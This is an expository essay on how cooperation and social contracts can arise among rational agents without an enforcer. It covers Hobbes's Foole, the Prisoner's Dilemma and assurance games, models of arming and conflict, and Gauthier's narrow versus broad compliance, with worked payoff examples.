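# How cooperation and social contracts emerge among rational agents without an enforcer

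## What are anarchy, cooperation and a social contract in game theory?

Anarchy, in political theory, is a setting in which no outside authority enforces agreements or protects possessions. Governments are in anarchy with one another because there is no world government. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye noted that governments in this position have had wars, arms races and trade wars, but have also formed concerts of great powers, controlled arms and agreed to tariff truces. The lack of an enforcer therefore removes one reason to cooperate, but doesn't determine how agents will behave.

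Cooperation here means acting in a way that benefits everyone involved if everyone does it, even though each may be tempted to act otherwise. A social contract is a set of rules for a group that its members have reason to accept. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose, gives precise versions of both ideas. We can use it to study the much older question of when rational agents would cooperate, and under what rules, if nobody made them.

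### Hobbes's question and the Foole

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after a decade of civil war, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live with no power over them all, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. He assumed that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. He reasoned that no one would therefore be safe, and everyone could hope to get what others have.

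From this he derived three causes of conflict. Competition turns two people against each other when both want something only one can have. Distrust, which he called "diffidence", makes people attack for safety. Anyone who plants a field can expect others to come in numbers and take it, and the invaders can expect the same from the next group, so striking first looks like the best protection. Glory makes people fight over a word or a smile for the sake of their reputation.

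Distrust is the most troubling of these causes because it can make people fight even if they aren't greedy. Hobbes thought some people would gladly live within modest bounds, but others enjoy conquest for its own sake. People who only defend themselves can't hold out against them for long, so the modest have to expand too. He used "war" to mean the whole period in which everyone knows that others are ready to fight, much as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. He thought this did so much damage because nobody farms, builds or trades if someone else may take the proceeds.

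To escape anarchy, Hobbes proposed that each person give up the right to take whatever he likes, provided that others do the same, since a person who disarms alone makes himself prey. Hobbes used the word "covenant" for a contract in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it. In the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he argued that when both sides are to perform later and no common power governs them, any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice. His remedy was a sovereign who could make the punishment for breaking a covenant larger than the gain.

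In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes gave the opposing case to a character he called the Foole. Springborg (2010) notes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that the Foole's opening line adapts a psalm about a fool who denies God. The Foole grants that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but he asks why that should matter. If reason tells each person to pursue his own good, then breaking a promise must sometimes be reasonable, above all when the prize, such as a kingdom, is large enough to put the winner beyond anyone's revenge.

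Hobbes's answer covers only cases where the other party has already kept its side of the agreement, or where some power can enforce it. He argued first that a person should judge an act by what he could reasonably expect from it, so a betrayal that happens to turn out well may still have been foolish. His second argument was that nobody survives a state of war alone, so people need allies. Someone who declares it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a defensive alliance only if its members make a mistake, and he cannot reasonably count on that.

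The second argument works well against a Foole who announces his view or whose breach is discovered. It works much less well against one who keeps quiet and has good grounds to think that nobody will find out. Hobbes must then claim that such grounds are never good enough, which depends on how well people detect cheats and could be false. The twentieth-century philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole by asking which dispositions benefit a person, rather than which acts do, as Hobbes had. Hobbes's reply is also in tension with his case for a sovereign, because if fear of losing allies is enough to make people keep their word, some covenants can hold without one.

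### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs represent whatever a player cares about, selfish or not. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gives the example of a sister whose interests include her brother's welfare. The siblings may still clash. Self-interest here means only that concern for others doesn't remove every conflict.

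The best-known game about cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Axelrod's short version of the book, two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented it about 1950. In the original story, two prisoners each choose between staying silent (cooperating) and informing on the other (defecting), without knowing what the other will do. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
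|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection earns A one point more in either case, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. A strategy *dominates* another if it does better whatever the other players do, and defection dominates cooperation for both players. Axelrod's definition also requires mutual cooperation to earn each player more than taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, since alternating between 3 and 0 averages 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. His everyday example is two countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain from free trade, yet each does better by keeping its own barriers whatever the other does.

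A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one, as the Nobel Prize's background paper of 2005 notes (players may have to choose at random for this to hold). In the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players cooperate, either gains by switching to defection. If only one defects, the other gains by defecting too, going from 0 to 1. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even when players can choose at random, because a player who sometimes cooperates would always do better by cooperating less often.

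Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to this result. Moving from 1 each to 2 each is a *Pareto improvement*, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is *efficient* when no Pareto improvement is possible. Mutual defection is the only inefficient cell in the table, and it's where rational players end up. An efficient outcome can still be unfair. The cell in which A gets 3 and B gets 0 is efficient, because any change that helps B makes A worse off.

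A player's *security level* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Cooperating guarantees A only 0, while defecting guarantees it 1, so A's security level is 1, the same as its payoff from mutual defection. In bargaining, an agent has no reason to sign an agreement worth less than its security level, since it can guarantee itself more without one.

The assurance game looks similar and behaves quite differently. Here the choice is between staying peaceful and attacking.

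| Assurance game | B stays peaceful | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays peaceful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is peaceful, A now does best to stay peaceful (4 against 3). If B attacks, A does best to attack (2 against 0). Neither strategy dominates. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, although mutual peace gives each party twice the payoff. A's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B being peaceful. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from peace and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from attacking, so peace is better only if *p* is above two thirds. There is a third equilibrium at exactly two thirds, in which both parties choose at random, but the slightest shift in confidence moves them out of it. Only attacking guarantees A its security level of 2. A party that is only 60 per cent sure its neighbour will be peaceful should attack, even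 though it wants peace and the neighbour may want it too.

The stag hunt, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, is closely related to this game. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt* (2004) that individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas in the stag hunt the rational choice depends on beliefs about the other player. Scholars still dispute which game Hobbes was describing. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* cites interpretations of his state of nature as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an assurance game.

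Rationality alone doesn't ensure that players reach the better of two equilibria, even when their interests coincide completely. Aumann and Sorin (1989) showed this with an example in which two players get 2 each if they both choose one option, 1 each if they both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing the worse option is an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to choose it does best to choose it as well.

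Talking first could let the parties reach a *self-enforcing agreement*, which is one that each party does best to keep if the others keep it, without outside enforcement. A promise of mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once fails this test, since each side gains by breaking it. A promise of mutual peace in the assurance game passes, but the promise may still not be believable. A party that secretly means to attack gets 3 if its neighbour stays peaceful and only 2 otherwise, so it too will promise peace, and the neighbour can't learn from the promise whether the party will attack. In the version of the stag hunt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, by contrast, a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does and so has nothing to gain by lying.

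Aumann argued that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers the other to make a particular choice, and the experiments in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* support his argument. Without communication, players settled on the worse equilibrium. Communication moved them towards the better one, but how far depended on the payoffs.

### Three meanings of "social contract"

Writers use the phrase for at least three things, and arguments often go wrong by sliding between them.

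In its oldest sense, a social contract is an actual agreement that people made to form a society, or that each person consents to on coming of age. Hobbes, John Locke and Rousseau all relied on consent, and on this view the agreement creates an obligation, as signing a lease does. This account is weak as history. Hobbes doubted that a war of all against all had ever prevailed over the whole world, and instead cited reports about peoples in America, what happens in civil wars, and his readers' habit of locking their doors at night.

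Most philosophers since John Rawls, who revived the tradition in the twentieth century, have used "social contract" to mean a hypothetical agreement. They ask which rules people would accept under suitable conditions, for instance if they were better informed or did not know their own place in society. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that such an agreement can't bind anyone, because a promise that an idealized version of a person would have made is not that person's promise. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that the agreement doesn't need to bind anyone, because its purpose is to reveal what reasons people have for accepting the rules. This seems right, but it leaves open whether people would follow them.

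Game theorists usually use "social contract" to mean an equilibrium that a group has settled on, whether or not anyone agreed to it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described property as roughly this kind of convention, in which I leave your goods alone because I see that this serves my interest as long as you leave mine alone. Vanderschraaf (1998), in *The Informal Game Theory in Hume's Account of Convention*, reads this account as anticipating game theory. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), treats fairness norms as a device that evolved to select one efficient equilibrium out of infinitely many.

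The standard example of a convention is driving on one side of the road, where nobody minds which side it is as long as everyone picks the same one. The political scientist Michael Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), thought Hume was wrong to extend the idea to property. People care a great deal about who owns what, and Hume himself argued that they would break the rules of property without a government to enforce them, so without one those rules are not an equilibrium.

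The two games show that a rule can fit one of these meanings without fitting the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would agree to a rule of mutual cooperation if someone could enforce it, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium when the game is played only once. In the assurance game, mutual attack is an equilibrium that nobody would choose in advance, while mutual peace is an equilibrium that the players would also agree to. The fact that a group has settled on a rule is therefore evidence that the rule is stable, but showing that it is good requires a separate argument.

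If a social contract can be an equilibrium, it may need no enforcer beyond its own members, and both Taylor and Axelrod used this idea to argue against Hobbes. Taylor disputed the claim that people need a state because they won't otherwise provide peace, security and other goods that benefit everyone, whether or not they contribute. He thought the Prisoner's Dilemma played once had little to do with anything important, since such problems recur and many of them are more like assurance games. He argued that even Hobbes's own premises show only that people need some kind of coercion, which need not come from a government. He also suspected that states create part of the need for themselves by breaking up small communities and letting habits of mutual help decay, though he admitted that his case for the decay was inconclusive. Axelrod, who called Hobbes's answer pessimistic, concentrated on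 repetition. If two players know which meeting will be their last, they will defect in it, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the meeting before, and so on back to the first. They can't reason this way if they don't know which meeting will be the last.

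## Why do agents who would prefer peace arm and attack?

An agent that would rather live in peace may attack because it doubts that its neighbours will stay peaceful. It may also arm because arms let it keep what it produces and take what others produce. Distrust can disappear once agents learn enough about each other, but even fully informed agents can benefit from arming to defend and seize goods.

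### How doubt leads to attack

The assurance game's threshold for staying peaceful is two-thirds because a party loses 1 point by attacking a peaceful neighbour and 2 points by trusting a hostile one. In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, the philosopher Michael Moehler uses different payoffs, with 0 for mutual attack and −2 for being attacked while peaceful, but he gets the same threshold because the losses are still 1 and 2 points.

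The more a party would lose in a surprise attack, the surer it must be that its neighbour will stay peaceful before it does the same. If a peaceful party lost 7 points when its neighbour attacked, it would do 9 points better by attacking too, and it would have to be 90 per cent sure of its neighbour before it stayed peaceful. Agents that wouldn't survive a first strike need far more trust to stay peaceful than agents that could absorb one.

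Doubt about what a neighbour wants can also lead peaceful agents to attack. Writers on Hobbes distinguish *moderates*, who have the payoffs of the assurance game, from *dominators*, who would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live in peace with it. If dominators always attack and make up more than a third of the population, a moderate who meets a stranger should attack, even if every other moderate would have kept the peace. With the higher loss from a surprise attack, the same is true if dominators make up more than a tenth.

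Moderates can end up fighting even when each knows that the other is a moderate. Suppose A knows that B is a moderate, but thinks that B sees a 40 per cent chance that A is a dominator. B would then see at most a 60 per cent chance that A will stay peaceful, which is too low for B to risk staying peaceful itself. A therefore expects B to attack, and should attack as well, solely because of what it thinks B believes. Reassuring B may not help, since a dominator would offer the same reassurance.

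### Models of Hobbes's war

Hobbes thought that life without a common power must end in war. Since the 1960s, philosophers have tried to find a game in which his conclusion follows from his premises.

In *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), Gauthier modelled the state of nature as a Prisoner's Dilemma and compared it to the problem of getting rival countries to disarm. War follows because everyone does better by attacking, whatever the others do. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) object in *Unravelling into war* that nobody in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefers peace to attacking a peaceful neighbour, yet Hobbes said that some people would gladly live within modest bounds. Distrust also can't explain war in this game, since a player who knew for certain that the other would cooperate would still defect.

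The philosopher Gregory Kavka let the players meet repeatedly, so that reputation matters. He pointed out that striking first is not always sensible, because it marks the attacker as especially dangerous and gives others a reason to eliminate him first. This is a good objection to Hobbes's argument, but the repeated game doesn't reliably yield Hobbes's war. If everyone knows which meeting is the last, rational players defect throughout. If the meetings have no known end and players care enough about the future, both peace and war can be equilibria.

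The philosopher Jean Hampton tried to rescue the argument by supposing that some people are too short-sighted to see that they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn reply that this attributes war to foolishness, whereas Hobbes thought attacking first was reasonable. Moehler agrees that some people may misread their situation, but says that even those who don't wouldn't generally cooperate, because they can't be sure of the others.

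Moehler therefore prefers the assurance game. He relies on the order of Hobbes's argument, in which one law of nature requires people to lay down their rights if others do too, and a separate law requires them to keep their covenants. On Moehler's reading, people in the state of nature face only the problem of assurance, and the temptation to cheat arises after they have set up a society. His model explains why people who want peace might fight, but it doesn't show that they must, because mutual peace is also an equilibrium. It also leaves out the dominators, whom Hobbes plainly included. If one party could visibly commit to peace first, the other would do best to follow, so war in this model seems to depend on both parties having to move at the same time.

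Hun Chung's 2015 model, as Schaefer and Sohn describe it, has both moderates and dominators, and nobody can tell which kind a stranger is. Chung shows that attack is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators, or if people value their lives highly enough. Both conditions appear in the example above, where the share of dominators needed for war fell from a third to a tenth as the cost of a surprise attack rose. But for an arbitrarily small share of dominators to be enough, people must value survival almost without limit. Schaefer and Sohn point out that Hobbes himself said the pains of life can lead people to count death as a good. They add that anyone who valued survival so highly would refuse to take even a slight risk for someone else's sake, which fits badly with Chung's aim of explaining war without assuming that everyone is selfish.

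Chung's players must also know a great deal, including how common each type is and that everyone else reasons correctly. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, considers such common knowledge unrealistic in anarchy. The people in his model instead learn from repeated encounters. Moderates who keep meeting dominators become readier to attack, which gives other moderates reason to do the same, so a few dominators can gradually lead everyone into war. In some versions the population settles into peace, depending on its starting state, but he concludes that war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances. Schaefer and Sohn object that he reaches this result by simulation rather than proof, and that without dominators his moderates mostly stay at peace.

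### How trust unravels

Schaefer and Sohn's own model needs neither dominators nor experience of being attacked. Two strangers meet in a situation with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but these now stand for resources rather than for everything a person cares about. Most people also dislike inequality. Someone who receives *x* while the other person receives *y* values the outcome at *x* − α|*x* − *y*|, where α measures modesty. (Dominators, who enjoy being ahead, have a negative α and a slightly different formula.)

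For someone with α = 1, exploiting a cooperator is worth 3 − 3 = 0, so mutual cooperation, worth 2, is better. Being exploited is worth −3, compared with 1 for mutual defection. This person therefore cooperates only if at least two thirds of the population do. In general, the required share is (1 + 3α)/(6α), which is five sixths for α = 1/2 and the whole population for α = 1/3. Anyone with α below 1/3 always defects, even if they take no pleasure in beating others, because they care more about the extra unit than about the inequality.

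Suppose α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and everyone knows this but can't observe anyone else's α. The sixth of the population with α below 1/3 will defect, so at most five sixths can cooperate. That is too few for people with α below 0.5, so they will defect too. Now at most 62.5 per cent can cooperate, which is too few even for people with an α of 1, who need two thirds. Everyone therefore defects, through reasoning alone and without having to meet a defector. If people could observe each other's α, about 69 per cent of pairs could cooperate.

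For populations spread evenly up to α = 1, Schaefer and Sohn prove the stronger result that any fraction of unconditional defectors, however small, destroys all cooperation. This result is less secure than it sounds, for two reasons.

The argument requires a lot of reasoning when only a small fraction of people are certain to defect. If the fraction is about 1.5 per cent, trust takes ten steps to collapse, and at each step people must be confident that strangers have followed all the previous ones. It's hard to believe that many people would be that confident.

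Whether cooperation unravels completely also depends on how α is distributed in the population. If α ran evenly from 0.2 to 2, unravelling would stop once everyone below 0.5 had defected, and the remaining five sixths could go on cooperating. Universal defection would still be an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that their argument holds only if the population is not too altruistic.

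They also count it against a model if war isn't its only equilibrium, because they want to reconstruct an argument that Hobbes presented as a deduction. Having other equilibria isn't a defect if the goal is to find out what happens in anarchy. Both war and peace are possible in the assurance game, which may be correct, and an evolving population can settle on either.

### The choice between producing and seizing

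In all these models, agents choose only whether to attack, and arms cost nothing. Real agents pay for arms even during long periods without fighting. Most economic theory does little to explain this because, as Skaperdas (2003) observes in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, its supposedly selfish agent haggles fiercely over prices but never takes anything by force. In 1954 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo dropped the assumption that agents never use force, but this had little effect on his colleagues. Jack Hirshleifer and others took up the idea from the late 1980s.

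Their basic tool is a *contest success function*, which gives each side's chance of winning a conflict from the amount of arms each has. If A has *a* units of arms and B has *b*, the usual form gives A a chance of

*p* = *a*^*m* / (*a*^*m* + *b*^*m*).

The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A side with twice as many arms as its opponent wins about 59 per cent of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67 per cent if it is 1, and 80 per cent if it is 2. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that *m* was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for medieval feudal levies.

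In the guns-and-butter model, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out in detail, each side divides its resources between arms and useful output. Give each side 100 units, and let every unit not spent on arms produce one unit of butter. All the butter is up for grabs, so A can expect *p* × (200 − *a* − *b*). One more unit of arms raises A's chance of winning but shrinks the prize by 1. A has the right amount of arms when these effects balance:

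(increase in *p* from one more unit of arms) × (200 − *a* − *b*) = *p*.

If both sides have equal arms, *p* is 1/2 and an extra unit raises it by *m*/(4*a*). Putting these into the condition gives *m*/(4*a*) × 2(100 − *a*) = 1/2. This simplifies to *a* = 100 × *m*/(1 + *m*), so each side spends the share *m*/(1 + *m*) of its resources on arms. Each side ends up with 100/(1 + *m*) units of butter on average.

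| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share spent on arms | Average butter for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one third | 66.7 |
| 1 | one half | 50 |
| 2 | two thirds | 33.3 |

If neither side armed, each would have 100 units of butter. But if B had no arms, A could make one unit of arms and end up with all 199 units of butter, so disarmament isn't an equilibrium. The model has no purely defensive option, since the same arms protect A's butter and threaten B's.

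Suppose that *m* = 1 and each side must choose either no arms or 50 units of arms. Two disarmed sides get 100 each, and two armed sides average 50 each. If only one is armed, it gets 150 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma multiplied by 50. Arming gains an agent 50 units whether or not its neighbour is armed, so trust makes no difference here, although it would solve the problem in the assurance game.

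These figures illustrate the logic and aren't estimates for any real conflict. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions.

### Unequal sides

A side that starts with more resources than the other may gain little from the advantage. Suppose A has 120 units and B has 80, with *m* = 1. Each side still puts 50 units into arms and can expect 50 units of butter, so the poorer side catches up completely by devoting a larger share of its resources to arms. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. His explanation was that fighting is more rewarding, relative to producing, for the poor than for the rich. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that the result need not hold when production has diminishing returns.

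Being more productive can be a disadvantage. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources and *m* is 1, but A makes 4 units of butter from each unit of resources and B makes only 1. A gives up four units of butter for each unit it puts into arms, while B gives up only one. A therefore puts about 42 units into arms and B about 83, so B wins two thirds of the time. If property were secure, A would have 400 units of butter and B would have 100, but in anarchy A can expect about 83 and B about 167.

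B is thus better off in anarchy than it would be if everyone simply kept what they made. It would agree to secure property only if A gave it something in return, which is one reason arms and the resources they use up matter when agents bargain over how to leave anarchy. Skaperdas sees the same logic in the repeated conquest of rich, settled states by poorer peoples from Central Asia. He also cites the economist Francisco Gonzalez, who found conditions under which a country would refuse a better technology, even for free, because adopting it would leave the country worse off. Skaperdas doesn't claim that productive societies are always weak, since he knows of some that were also powerful.

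### Why armed agents mostly settle, and why they sometimes don't

Armed agents need not fight. War destroys things, its outcome is uncertain, and it can leave the winner with more land than its people can work. Both sides usually do better by dividing the goods in proportion to their chances of winning, and arms then serve as bargaining power.

But settlement doesn't necessarily reduce arming. Skaperdas considers two sides that dispute a fixed amount of goods and pay for their arms separately. Suppose 100 units are at stake, a war would destroy half of them, and *m* is 1. If the sides expect to fight, each buys 12.5 units of arms and can expect to end up with 12.5 units after paying for them. If they expect to divide the goods in proportion to their chances of winning, each buys 25 units of arms and ends up with 25. They arm more because their arms now determine how 100 units are divided,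 rather than who wins the 50 left after a war.

A different rule for dividing the goods would prevent much of this waste. Each side could first take what it would expect to get from a war, and the two could then split equally the 50 units they saved by not fighting. Arms would then affect only half the goods, so each side would buy 12.5 units of arms and keep 37.5 units. Skaperdas concludes that norms against using threats can reduce arming without an authority to enforce them. But he assumes that both sides follow the rule, and the norm works only if they resist the temptation to ignore it.

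Wars still happen when the sides misjudge each other, or when one knows something that the other doesn't. Skaperdas thinks another cause deserves more attention. A victory today may remove the rival for good, and with it the need to keep arming. In his example, two sides share 100 units in each of two periods and need 20 units of arms each. Settling gives each side 30 per period. Fighting now destroys 20 units and leaves each side with an expected 20 this period, but the winner gets all 100 units in the next period and needs no arms, so each side can expect 50 then. If *d* is the weight the sides give to the next period, war is better when 20 + 50*d* > 30 + 30*d*, or when *d* is above one half.

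In this example, both sides know everything relevant and would prefer lasting disarmament, which would give them 50 in each period. They fight because neither can commit to disarming. Caring about the future often helps cooperation when agents know they will keep meeting, but here it hurts cooperation because one war can end the relationship.

### When anarchy gives way to hierarchy

Some armed standoffs last a very long time. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) describes anarchy as a spontaneous order rather than chaos. Its examples include rivalry between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners and claim jumpers in California, and elephant seals fighting over females. In each, the contestants divide their effort between using what they have and fighting to keep or enlarge it.

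Hirshleifer found that such an order can last only under two conditions. First, the returns to extra fighting effort must diminish strongly, which requires a low enough *m*. If a small lead in arms wins nearly everything, the contest is unlikely to stay balanced. Second, each contestant's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. If that minimum is 40 units in the guns-and-butter table, both sides can survive with *m* at 0.5 or 1, but with *m* at 2 they spend so much on arms that their incomes fall below it.

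Anarchy can break down into what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources. Fish in the open sea live like this because their food moves too much to be worth defending. Anarchy can also turn into hierarchy, where someone gains enough power to impose order on the rest.

Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objected that Hirshleifer had overlooked peaceful anarchy. He argued that because fighting is wasteful, people have reason to agree on rules of ownership or take disputes to an arbitrator, and they can shun anyone who ignores the ruling. Dowd accepted Hirshleifer's analysis of violent anarchy and agreed that such anarchy is fragile. They disagree partly about words, since one of Hirshleifer's definitions of anarchy excludes settings that social pressure or a higher authority regulates effectively. But if "anarchy" covers every setting without an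 outside enforcer, Dowd is right that people can escape violence without hierarchy.

Hierarchy can begin with conquest. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) traces this idea to the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued in the 1970s that people who were better at using force would overpower the weak and impose a government. In Skaperdas's two-period example, they have a motive to attack because the winner no longer has to arm against a rival. Tullock thought that even the conquered could benefit, because a ruler who stops everyone else from using force makes it worthwhile to produce again.

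James Buchanan, who worked with Tullock, thought people would instead create a state by contract, each accepting an enforcer to escape a Prisoner's Dilemma over property. Winston Bush, whose model of predation started this line of research, argued that people first reach a balance of power and then all gain by agreeing on rules. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, people hire protection agencies and one agency comes to dominate. It eventually becomes a minimal state by barring risky competitors and protecting their clients in compensation. This process requires neither a conqueror nor a general agreement.

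An enforcer doesn't have to catch every cheat to make cooperation worthwhile. In one of Moehler's examples, each person gets 4 from mutual cooperation, 6 from cheating undetected, and −2 from cheating and being caught by the sovereign. If the chance of detection is three in eight, cheating yields 3 on average, so someone who expects others to cooperate does best to cooperate too. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above one in four would be enough.

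It's much harder to ensure that the enforcer serves the people it rules. In *Proprietary Public Finance*, Skaperdas (2011) argues that many historical states resembled private property, run to maximize the owner's tax revenue minus the costs of governing. Anthony de Jasay, a critic of contract theories of the state, asked what would stop such a ruler from using his power to enforce agreements to serve his own ends. A contract among the subjects doesn't solve this problem, because they would need another enforcer to hold the ruler to it.

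Competition among rulers doesn't necessarily help either. Rulers have reason to fight over a state that yields a large income, and Skaperdas cites research in which rivals use up all the gains from order in fighting one another. Hierarchy may then replace fighting among neighbours with fighting among rulers, who command far more arms and have no authority above them.

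## Why are agents who cooperate predictably exploited?

Agents might try to do without a ruler, who may serve only himself, by making their own cooperation certain. This works in the assurance game when both sides are moderates, since only doubt keeps them from peace. But a dominator will attack a neighbour it is certain will stay peaceful, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma every player is tempted to exploit a partner who is certain to cooperate.

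Some agents cooperate whatever others do, and some accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal. Others end up cooperating because they always pick whatever earns them the most, even when an opponent has set the terms. All three habits are predictable, and opponents can exploit each in a different way.

### Cooperating whatever others do

An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0 against a defector and then cooperates again. The defector gets 3 every time and loses nothing by continuing to defect.

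Exploitation of unconditional cooperators also harms third parties. Suppose that pairs of agents from a large population play many rounds together. A share *d* of the population always defects, a share *u* always cooperates, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who cooperate until their partner defects. Ignoring the first round, a defector gets 3 per round from unconditional cooperators and 1 from everyone else, which averages 1 + 2*u*. A conditional cooperator gets 1 from defectors and 2 from everyone else, which averages 2 − *d*. When defectors are rare, they earn less than conditional cooperators if *u* is below one half and more if it is above one half. If agents copy whoever earns the most, too many unconditional cooperators will cause defectors to spread, which lowers the average payoff of conditional cooperators.

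Such a population can arise by chance. Without defectors, conditional and unconditional cooperators both get 2, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards.

Even a player that can sustain cooperation with others may exploit an unconditional cooperator. Under a strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift*, a player repeats its last move if it paid well and switches if it didn't. Two such players can cooperate for long stretches. But if one of them defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a payoff of 3, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) attributes part of the strategy's success in evolutionary tournaments to its ability to exploit unconditional cooperators.

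### Accepting any deal that brings a gain

An agent that never lets anyone cheat it can still do badly if it agrees to poor terms. Suppose two agents can produce 10 units together and nothing apart. If one will accept any gain, and the other knows this, the other can offer 1 unit and keep 9. Accepting is reasonable once the offer is made, since 1 is better than 0. But the other agent offered so little because it knew the first would accept.

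In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called this readiness *broad compliance*. An agent with *narrow compliance* cooperates only on terms that are at least roughly fair. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights* (Saar, 2021) sets out his two arguments for narrow compliance.

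First, broad compliance invites exploitation. Gauthier imagined masters who spend heavily on keeping slaves obedient, while the slaves suffer from the violence. Both sides would gain if the slaves served voluntarily, so the masters free them on that condition. Gauthier argued that the former slaves would have no reason to keep this bargain, because only the coercion had made it attractive. People disposed to keep such bargains would also encourage others to use force first and negotiate afterwards. Buchanan replied that the former slaves might have good reason to keep the bargain, because the masters could always go back to force. His reply is convincing for people whom the masters can easily enslave again, but Gauthier's argument is better advice for people who can still affect whether others find coercion worthwhile.

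In his second argument, Gauthier assumes that a disposition that is rational for one person must be rational for everyone. Broad compliance fails this test because others do better by holding out for more when they deal with a broadly compliant person. Demanding more than a fair share also fails because it works only on people who will accept less. Gauthier concluded that only narrow compliance passes.

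The philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that individuals would still have reason to abandon narrow compliance, the policy of cooperating only on fair terms. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) explains their objection using a society where nearly everyone is narrowly compliant and a few unjust people insist on most of the gains. Someone who switches to broad compliance keeps her fair deals and adds some unfair ones that still benefit her, and her switch has almost no effect on how many people are unjust. Everyone else has the same reason to switch, but if they all do, injustice becomes profitable. In a society of broad compliers, a lone narrow complier would give up deals with the unjust and deter hardly anyone.

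A broad complier in a mostly narrow society is a *second-order free rider*: it cooperates but leaves the burden of punishing or refusing exploiters to others. Koons models the choice between narrow and broad compliance as a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, where narrow compliance counts as cooperating and broad compliance as defecting.

This objection is strongest when exploiters make the same demand of everyone. Suppose one kind of exploiter always demands 9 of the 10 units, while another demands as much as each partner will accept. A broad complier gets 1 unit from either kind. A narrow complier gets nothing from the first and 5 from the second. Narrow compliance is therefore better for the individual if more than a fifth of exploiters adjust their demands. A narrow complier then benefits from its own refusals, so it doesn't need to care about deterring exploitation in general.

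### A game of Unjust, Narrow and Broad

Koons built a three-player game to examine the free-rider problem. Each player chooses one of three dispositions. An Unjust player demands the largest share and can deal only with Broad players. A Narrow player deals on fair terms with Narrow and Broad players, and a Broad player will deal with anyone. The table shows what one player gets from each choice, depending on what the other two choose.

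| The other two players | Choosing Unjust | Choosing Narrow | Choosing Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Unjust | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One Unjust, one Narrow | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| One Unjust, one Broad | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both Narrow | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One Narrow, one Broad | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Both Broad | 6 | 5 | 5 |

If all three players cooperate fairly, each gets 5. A player who exploits two Broad players at once gets 6, and a player with no one to deal with gets 0.

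A strategy *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Broad weakly dominates Narrow because it earns 1 more whenever at least one of the other two agents is Unjust, and the same when neither is.

If all three players are Narrow, each gets 5 and nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it's fragile, because a player who sees any chance that another will turn Unjust does better by being Broad.

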